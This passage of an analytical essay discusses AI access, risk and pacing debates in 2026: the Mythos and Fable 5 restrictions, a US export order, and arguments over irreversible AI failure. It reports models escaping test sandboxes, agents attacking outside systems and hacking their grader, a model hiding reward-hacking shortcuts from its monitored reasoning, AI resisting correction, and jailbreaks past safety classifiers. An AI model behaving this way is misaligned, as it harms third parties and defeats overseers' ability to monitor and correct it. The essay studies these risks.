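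Hoffman's historical argument is only a partial reply. Past machines did not make people powerless, but Kulveit and colleagues say those machines either made workers more productive or replaced them at narrow tasks, leaving other tasks for people. They expect AI eventually to compete at nearly every mental task. They also distinguish *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to afford food and energy, from *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Under relative disempowerment, people would have plenty of access to AI and plenty of benefit from it but hardly any control, and they might not object until it was too late to do much about it.

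Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account treats technology as if it developed by itself and society just put up with it. The account includes feedback that makes the loss of control worse but none that slows it down. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, quarrelled over them and organised against them. Jedlička borrows the image of an invention opening a door that people must decide to walk through. People's expectations also affect what happens, as when a rumour of bankruptcy ruins a healthy bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that fear of powerful AI could provoke before the AI exists.

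Jedlička's reply makes a smooth, unnoticed decline much less plausible. Americans are already fighting data centres over their electricity bills, and few of them need a theory of disempowerment to do so. But the reply shows only that events could take many courses, and some of the conflicts could end badly. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipated the objection that people would notice and resist. They answer that companies with a stake in replacing people would use their money to shape the laws and opinions that might stop them.

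People can also resist more easily while they still have labour to withhold. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and it will stop working if AI can take over their jobs right away. So the reply is strongest for the next few years and weaker after that, unless people use those years to secure rights and incomes that do not depend on their labour being needed.

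## Claude Mythos and Fable: a developer and a government restrict access

Unlike a flattering chatbot, which mostly harms its user, an AI system that is good at breaking into computers mostly harms other people, and the user who does the damage gets what they asked for. In April 2026 Anthropic announced such a system and kept it from the public. In June it launched a public version with safeguards, and three days later a US government order led it to switch that version off. Both restrictions went against the early, broad access that Hoffman and Beato recommend, but Anthropic's had a much clearer justification than the government's.

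### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

All large programs contain mistakes. Some are *vulnerabilities*, which let an outsider crash a computer, steal data or take control. An *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of one. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

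Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before anyone could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, calls this arrangement *differential access*.

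Although Glasswing restricted access, it had something in common with the method of *Superagency*. Hoffman and Beato advise developers to start with limited groups of users, and Hoffman has long wanted early rules against cybercrime. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to eventually offer equally capable models to everyone. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous public model, where a failure would matter less. In effect, it proposed to deploy the safeguards iteratively while holding back the ability they were meant to control.

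### How large the advance was

Anthropic had little reason to withhold Mythos Preview unless it was better at hacking than models already on sale. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had rated the two models about equal, but they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

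Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl was already heavily audited software, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before.

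The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, however, AISI could not determine whether the model could carry out such attacks on well-defended systems.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's results don't rule out his claim about finding vulnerabilities. But they are much less consistent with the idea that the whole advance was publicity, because the clearest improvement was in exploiting vulnerabilities, which an attacker needs to do after finding them.

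### The case for a head start

Attackers and defenders search the same software. If defenders find and repair a flaw first, an attacker who later gets an equally good model won't be able to exploit it. Anthropic expected other companies to build such models soon, so it wanted defenders to use the time before then. Epoch AI's estimate suggests they had until around November 2026, when models would have reached the same level if progress had continued at its earlier pace. The confidence interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that the industry needed time to prepare in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

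The value of a head start depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders can fix before it ends. On 22 May, Anthropic published early results in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own and other important software. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

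Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and was waiting to report another 827. Even if maintainers had made all 75 patches since 7 April, they would have needed about two more years at that pace to fix the rest. Anthropic expected the pace to improve, since many of the reports were new. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

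The same post contains a good argument for broad access. Anthropic had recently released a security tool for businesses. It used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, and helped them patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Businesses could work faster because they were repairing their own code, so the result does not show that the weaker model is a better tool. But giving a good model to many people who can fix vulnerabilities may sometimes improve security more than giving the best model to a few.

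Outsiders have had trouble checking how much Glasswing achieved. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and could not match its entries to the claim of 421 fixes. Developers sometimes repair a flaw without a public notice, so the mismatch does not prove the number was wrong. Still, a programme that limits public access in return for more security should be able to show how much security it has provided.

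### Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release a model of this kind to the public, but 18 days later it released one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this public version came less than three months after the company restricted Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations. Anthropic later explained that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

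On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 relied heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Fable 5 passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

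That is a small share, but most of the people it affected were probably doing nothing wrong. If one session in 10,000 is a real attack and the classifiers interrupt 4% of sessions, they interrupt at least 399 harmless sessions for every attack they stop. Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that it could release the rest of the model's abilities quickly. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks it had missed.

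Testers tried to *jailbreak* Fable 5, or word requests to get past its safeguards. In one contest, they spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal* jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The British institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic admitted that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it would catch anyone who used them.

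### The export order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including to give access to any foreign person in the world, even its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the rule applied "until further notice" and that each licence had to be "individually-validated".

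Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

| Date in 2026 | Access to Fable 5 | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
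| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Government approves selected US organisations |
| 1 July | General public again, with a stricter classifier | Selected US organisations, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on an export rule about such users and on a 2018 law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. He gave no evidence that anyone was about to misuse the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not say which military uses he had in mind, and that a rule about intelligence services in particular countries is an odd basis for excluding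 foreigners everywhere.

His legal authority for the order was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, and members of Congress asked for its factual basis in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

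By Anthropic's account, the event that prompted the order was quite small. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, but that every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

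The government still had a reason to take a bypass seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called dangerous. An official who learned on a Friday that someone had got past them could not know over a weekend how much further the bypass would go. That uncertainty would have justified a short suspension while experts investigated, but it is a poor argument for sorting users by nationality, since an American criminal could do as much damage as a foreign one.

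Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that both sides confirmed the decision.

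### Hoffman's objection

Hoffman discussed the order on a podcast while Fable 5 was still offline. Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman saw neither a principle behind it nor the predictability people expect under the rule of law. It looked to him as if the government had already quarrelled with Anthropic and decided to "hit them with a stick". He called this "autocratic willy-nilly" and was most troubled that Anthropic had suffered while OpenAI had not. He conceded that there might be a legitimate cybersecurity reason for the order.

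Some of the record supports him. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, a company could do everything the government asked and still lose its product three days later. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

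His complaint about unequal treatment soon became somewhat weaker. On 26 June, at the government's request, another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, so the government was evidently not worried about Anthropic alone. The other developer had agreed in advance, however, whereas Anthropic had received an order with a threat of prosecution.

Hoffman's objection is more useful because he accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a model, and asks it to do so by a rule that companies can know beforehand. Anthropic largely agrees, and says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool", which fairly describes a measure that affected every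 customer because of one technique.

A better rule might resemble the jailbreak scale that Anthropic has begun to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. But the companies writing the scale also want to sell the models, so a government that adopted it would need its own experts to score jailbreaks.

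### Who decides on access

Under Glasswing, one company, Anthropic, chose which organisations would have the best tool for securing software. Many of its first choices were among the largest companies in the world, partly for the good reason that billions of people use their products. A small software maker outside the programme had to defend itself with weaker tools. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Entry now depends less on whom Anthropic knows, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

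*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that people should stop trusting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with so much power, whether or not his concern is genuine. The paper is about the speed of AI development, but its objection applies at least as well to access. Even a company that withholds a model for good reasons gains time to use it while others can't. The June order shows that government control is not necessarily safer, since officials can use it against a company they dislike.

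The public also learns about a model more slowly when access is restricted. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who suspected hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Epoch AI's careful answer came two months after the announcement and depended on benchmark results and reports from companies that Anthropic had given access. If the model had been public, thousands of people could have started testing it on the first day, but some of them would have looked for ways to break into a hospital's computer systems.

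Giving independent evaluators access can recover part of this knowledge. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had given outsiders, including the AI testing group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators can check a company's claims about a model's dangers without the company releasing the model to everyone. But they are much less likely to find the unexpected good uses that Hoffman hopes millions of people will discover by experimenting.

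### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making safety measures keep up with development. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

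The pause is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that the safeguards were good enough for Fable 5. A filter that lets through one attack in a thousand may be acceptable for a model that can do moderate damage, but not for a successor that can do a hundred times more. Each increase in capability therefore raises the standard the filter must meet. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he hopes that such examples will put pressure on other companies. However, the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic alone will judge when the classifiers are ready.

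Keeping a model from the public does not contain it either. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their developers' test environments. In some cases, while trying to complete a task, they broke into real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in any test. The developers' own tests caused these incidents, so a ban on public release would not have stopped them.

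Developers have to start protecting against such incidents before release, with stronger barriers around the tests and closer monitoring of what a model does during them. Anthropic seems to have concluded something similar, because it also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The incidents weaken Hoffman's case for learning from public use in one respect, since a developer may have to make a model safe before it has any users. They also weaken the case that restricting release is sufficient.

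### When the user is an attacker

Learning from use works when somebody notices a harm and traces it to the AI system. A person who gets bad medical advice may complain to the developer, but an attacker who gets a working exploit has reason to keep quiet. The victim sees a break-in and usually can't tell which tools the intruder used. The developer of a hosted model can search its records, which is why Anthropic's 30-day retention matters. But this leaves detection entirely to the developer and requires it to keep the conversations of many innocent customers.

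Attackers also make rare faults much less rare. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past a filter, an ordinary user will almost never see it fail. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − (0.9999)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, unless the developer notices and blocks them first. And they need to succeed only once, because they can then share what they obtained. A failure rate from ordinary conversations, however accurate, therefore says little about safety against people who are trying to cause the failure.

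The condition that fails most seriously is that the harm must stay small until the developer corrects its cause. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, the flattery stopped. But if a model gives an attacker an exploit, the attacker still has it after the developer improves the filter. The exploit keeps working against each organisation that runs the vulnerable software until that organisation installs a patch, and the Glasswing figures show how slowly that can happen. Victims can often rebuild their computers afterwards, but they can't make stolen medical records private again.

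The developer also has less reason than usual to correct the fault, because the victims may not be its customers. The kind of liability Hoffman supports would help, but only where a victim could prove which model the attacker used. For now, the pressure comes more from governments and from the developer's concern for its reputation, and both were strong in June.

Public use can still teach developers about their safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5 within days of its launch, and Anthropic closed it within three weeks. Only wide use could have shown how often the classifiers would interrupt innocent programmers. But the gap did little harm because friendly researchers reported it and because, by Anthropic's tests, it exposed nothing very dangerous. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit other jailbreaks for review. A developer can arrange much of that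 testing before a general release by paying skilled outsiders to attack the protected model.

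## Failures that cannot be corrected after release, and the calls to slow down

The most serious safety objection to learning from public release is about an AI system that its developer can't repair or switch off. When an attacker uses a chatbot to steal medical records, the theft is permanent, but the developer can still fix the chatbot or shut it down. With a misaligned AI that could resist its developers, there might be no second try, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still correct the system.

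### Why there might be no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the fullest popular statement of this objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards a model for useful behaviour, but nobody writes the aims that produce this behaviour or can reliably read them afterwards. An aim that fitted the training can have unexpected results once the system has more options. Similarly, natural selection shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

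A system with an unintended aim has a reason to avoid correction, because it will not achieve the aim if somebody retrains it or switches it off. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it anyway. A system that plans well enough to work out what would stop it can resist correction even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death.

While such a system is too weak to resist successfully, its best plan is to cooperate. Its developers might see years of good behaviour and learn very little about what it would do once it could succeed. Since they could only run their tests before that point, their methods would have to work the first time the system was strong enough to resist.

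Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach afterwards. Even a remote repair can go wrong. In 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, controllers sent it new battery software that overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. They never regained contact, so they could not fix the mistake. Unlike a probe, an AI could also act to stop engineers from finding the fault.

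The certainty in the book's title is much harder to defend than the basic worry, because the conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build superintelligence, a 50% chance that it then has seriously unintended aims, a 50% chance that a system with such aims resists correction, and a 50% chance that it succeeds. The chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

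or 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can doubt most of the argument and still be left with a risk that almost nobody would accept for any other product.

Some people who build AI give estimates of about this size. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with the warning and put the risk above 10%. These are personal judgements, and Anthropic probably attracts people who worry about AI. Still, 10% is about ten times an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, so it fails Hoffman's test, which compares a risk with the drive to the airport.

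### The gradualist reply

Gradualists expect AI to become more capable in many small steps. If they are right, developers can release a flawed system, see how it fails and fix the problem in the next one, as they have done with chatbots so far. *Superagency* relies on this expectation of gradual progress, as does OpenAI's 2025 account of AI progress as a continuous series of systems.

The two sides often argue about speed, but they disagree more fundamentally about whether any AI system, or group of systems acting together, will ever exist that would succeed in taking control if it tried. If so, people's first encounter with such a system has to go well, whether it takes two years or thirty to develop. Advancing in small steps helps people prepare for that encounter but doesn't let them avoid it.

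A gradualist can answer in two ways. The first is that no AI system will be able to take control, because equally capable systems run by other organisations would contain it. This works only if the other systems do not share its fault, and companies that use similar methods and data may well produce similar faults. The second answer accepts that there may be a critical first try but holds that, by then, people will have had so much practice, and so much help from earlier AI, that success is likely. That is plausible, but a weak system that tries to take control and fails gives developers only indirect evidence about a system strong enough to succeed.

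Some more invented numbers show what the small steps have to achieve. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending in a failure that nobody can correct. If developers take ten steps instead, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, the overall risk is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40%, which is hardly better. To bring it down to 5%, they would have to reduce the risk of each step to about half a percent. Dividing the journey into stages therefore helps mainly if developers learn enough at each stage to make the next one much safer. In reality the early steps carry almost no risk of this kind. Nearly all of it would come in the last few, when the lessons of the early steps are oldest.

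Gradual change could also make a loss of control harder to notice. If people hand over decisions to AI little by little, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there may be no obvious last chance to change course. So for gradualism to work, people also have to notice the faults and be able to act on them in time.

### Faults that correction can hide

Noticing the faults may be the harder part. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected result.

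The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean it had taken fewer. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought the training was going very well. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The result is a problem for any method that relies on repeated correction, because the correction damaged the evidence developers would use to decide whether it had worked. Training made the model less likely to write the penalized words, and this did not require a secret plan on the model's part.

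Even when training does not encourage concealment, repeated correction leaves hidden faults behind. Suppose a system has 90 faults that its developer can detect and 10 that it cannot, and that each round of repairs removes 80% of the detectable faults and, by luck, 5% of the others. After three rounds, the developer has

90 × 0.2^3 ≈ 0.7 detectable faults

10 × 0.95^3 ≈ 8.6 hidden faults

The system has improved, since about nine of the hundred faults remain. But the developer can detect almost none of those nine and would probably conclude that the work was nearly finished. In Google's case, the penalty made the problem worse by hiding some shortcuts.

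Public release would have done little to expose these shortcuts. A customer whose program passes its tests will usually be satisfied, and may not discover for months that it does nothing else. Finding the change required a developer with access to the training run and a way to detect shortcuts that the model did not mention. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test results are reassuring about ordinary attempts at sabotage, but less so about a system that could recognise the test.

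### Raskin and Hoffman on pausing

If faults take time to find, the obvious response is to allow more time to find them. Soon after campaigners issued another open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Aza Raskin and Hoffman discussed this on the podcast that the Center for Humane Technology republished. Raskin conceded that technological progress may be inevitable, but said that the way companies release it is not. He argued that they are deploying AI faster than any previous technology even though they cannot control it, and that competition gives them every reason to cut corners on safety. He added that people who want to beat China imagine they are racing towards a weapon they can control, when nobody has yet shown that they can.

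Raskin cited *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper in which AI models competed for sales and for likes and other engagement on social media, with instructions to be safe and truthful. As Raskin remembered it, an 8% gain in engagement came with a 188% increase in disinformation. The models that distorted the truth won more attention, which shows how competition can make a competitor behave worse without anyone choosing that result. The example concerns rival chatbots, though, and rival companies may behave differently.

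When the co-host, Aria Finger, asked if he therefore supported the pause, Raskin said the question was too simple. He wanted companies to find a way to coordinate and develop AI differently, because people still want its benefits.

Hoffman called pause letters "frankly dumb". He argued that people who care about humanity's future might slow down in response, but the others would carry on, leaving the design of AI to those who cared least. He did not believe that even 80% or 90% of developers would stop at the same time. He thought competition with China was a real concern, but said that some groups within the American technology industry would also keep going.

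He took the danger fairly seriously. He said the chance that Raskin was right was above zero, which he found "stunning", but he rejected a 60% chance of extinction, a figure he brought up while discussing Geoffrey Hinton. He thought only an asteroid on a collision course would justify a number like that. He wanted critics to accept that there would be a race and suggest ways to improve the odds within it. He supported better control of AI but called complete control a chimera, noting that programmers had never made formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, work effectively.

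Hoffman's reply is a strong argument against a long voluntary pause, but a much weaker one against a short pause by the leading company. If a careful company is six months ahead of its rivals and stops for six weeks, it still leads by about four and a half months and still designs the best AI. If governments impose a pause, the reply applies only to countries that do not enforce it.

His remark about control supports Raskin's position more than his own, because if developers can never be sure of controlling an AI system, they have a reason to hesitate before building one that could do irreparable damage if control failed. Raskin's position is also incomplete, because he had no worked-out plan for getting competitors to coordinate, though the head of one of those competitors had proposed one by September 2026.

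### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was not asking anyone to stop training. Progress would still seem fast, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next ones. The second reason was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that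 within 6 to 12 months a group with the same faults and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Gradualists and their critics can both cite this incident in support of their views. For a gradualist, it was a failure that people survived, noticed and learned from, well before AI could do something worse. Amodei accepts all of that but thinks worse failures may come soon. Correction then works only if developers can fix a fault before models with the same fault become truly dangerous. OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within a week but took well over a year to measure the wider mental health problem. On Amodei's timeline, a fault that took that long to understand would not be fixed in time.

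Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month later, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. The report covers only Google, and Anthropic and OpenAI may be further along. If Google's finding holds more widely, developers have more time between steps, and the case for gradual correction is stronger than Amodei thinks.

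Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study such behaviour directly, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Iterative deployment relies on similar reasoning, as it also treats working systems as the best source of lessons. Amodei adds that learning those lessons takes time, and that developers currently move on too soon.

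Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He admitted that the later steps would be harder, and that some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support.

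OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a few days before Amodei's essay, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements, including shared tests, independent assessment and incident reports. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would support international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Altman then backed pacing, saying progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because precautions such as monitoring have real costs. OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators.

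These responses partly refute Hoffman's prediction that only the conscientious would listen, since several of the people who listened ran leading AI companies. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and had his own plan for an industry standards body. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia refused. Zuckerberg argued that legal liability already gives every company a reason to train its models safely, and Huang argued that market forces make new laws unnecessary. Huang's argument fits the incident that alarmed Amodei poorly, because Hugging Face was not a customer that OpenAI could lose by attacking it. Liability covers the incident better, provided that the damage is small enough for a company to pay.

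Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went much further in November and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He had once preferred narrow technical rules, but said that companies had blocked them for years. His pause would exempt specialised models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure.

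This last detail separates the public access that *Superagency* argues for from the speed of development. Under such a pause, billions of people could keep experimenting with today's AI, and developers could keep correcting it. Hoffman's smartphone medical assistant needs only technology that he says already exists. People would lose whatever future models might have done for them, such as finding cures sooner, which is a real loss but a different one from losing access.

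Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". For now this seems exaggerated, since the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But if better methods let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring might have to cover clusters as small as about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, which would fit in a garage. Anyone who wants a lasting pause has to defend monitoring of this kind or explain why it won't be necessary.

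### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic provided the first practical test on 30 November, when it delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

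A six-week delay could plausibly gain only two to three days, since Anthropic can still improve its methods during that time and its rivals have not stopped at all. If the estimate is about right, one company can do little on its own. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and Anthropic would need roughly 120 to 180 such delays to gain a single year.

The test supports Hoffman's prediction that a pause by one conscientious company does very little to slow the field. His other prediction, that such a pause would hand the technology to careless people, looks less likely at this scale, since a company that loses six weeks remains a leading company. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve its own security and alignment, because that protects people from Anthropic's next model whatever other companies do. It could also make a joint agreement easier by showing that a company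 can slow down and survive, though its value for that purpose depends on whether any other company follows.

### Hoffman's essay and the book

Hoffman published "AI for All Americans" on 16 September, within days of Amodei's first essay. He writes that the existential risk from AI is "genuine" and complicated, and that many experts are debating it in good faith. He describes Amodei's call to slow the most powerful models and put evaluators inside companies as a serious attempt to reconcile safety with technological leadership. He welcomes Altman's agreement as a sign that collaboration is possible. But he rejects a moratorium and thinks the proposals lack a critical element, a plan for getting the benefits of AI to ordinary Americans.

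The table compares these views with the book and with what Hoffman said in the week it came out.

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | The doomers' fear; accidental killer robots are a very remote possibility | Genuine and complicated |
| Pace | Hurry, but let developers change pace as they learn | Applauds plans to slow the most powerful models |
| Outside checks | Companies test their models and show the government the results | Applauds evaluators who work inside the companies |
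| Moratorium | Other groups will not hold back | Gives power to less accountable people and hostile countries |
| Benefits | Access for billions, spreading largely as smartphones did | Governments and companies should negotiate them |
| Public fear of AI | Much like past fears of new technology | Reasonable, given what the industry says and what people have experienced |

Hoffman's position on existential risk has changed, but less than it first appears. At the book's launch, he cited killer robots to Marketplace as an example of people taking precaution too far. He now brings up existential risk to explain why the public has a right to answers. But he had already told Raskin that the chance was above zero, and "genuine" could describe anything from one in a thousand to one in two. By using the word, he commits to taking the risk seriously but doesn't indicate how much progress he would give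 up to reduce it.

His support for pacing is a clearer change. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) asked if he agreed with Donald Trump's Silicon Valley supporters that it was time to ease up on the rigorous regulation of the Biden years. He said he did, and hoped for "much more enablement of technology innovation". The book's introduction allows developers to change pace when new evidence justifies it, so he can support Amodei without contradicting the book. But the book leaves this decision to developers, whereas Amodei wants agreed limits that outsiders can check.

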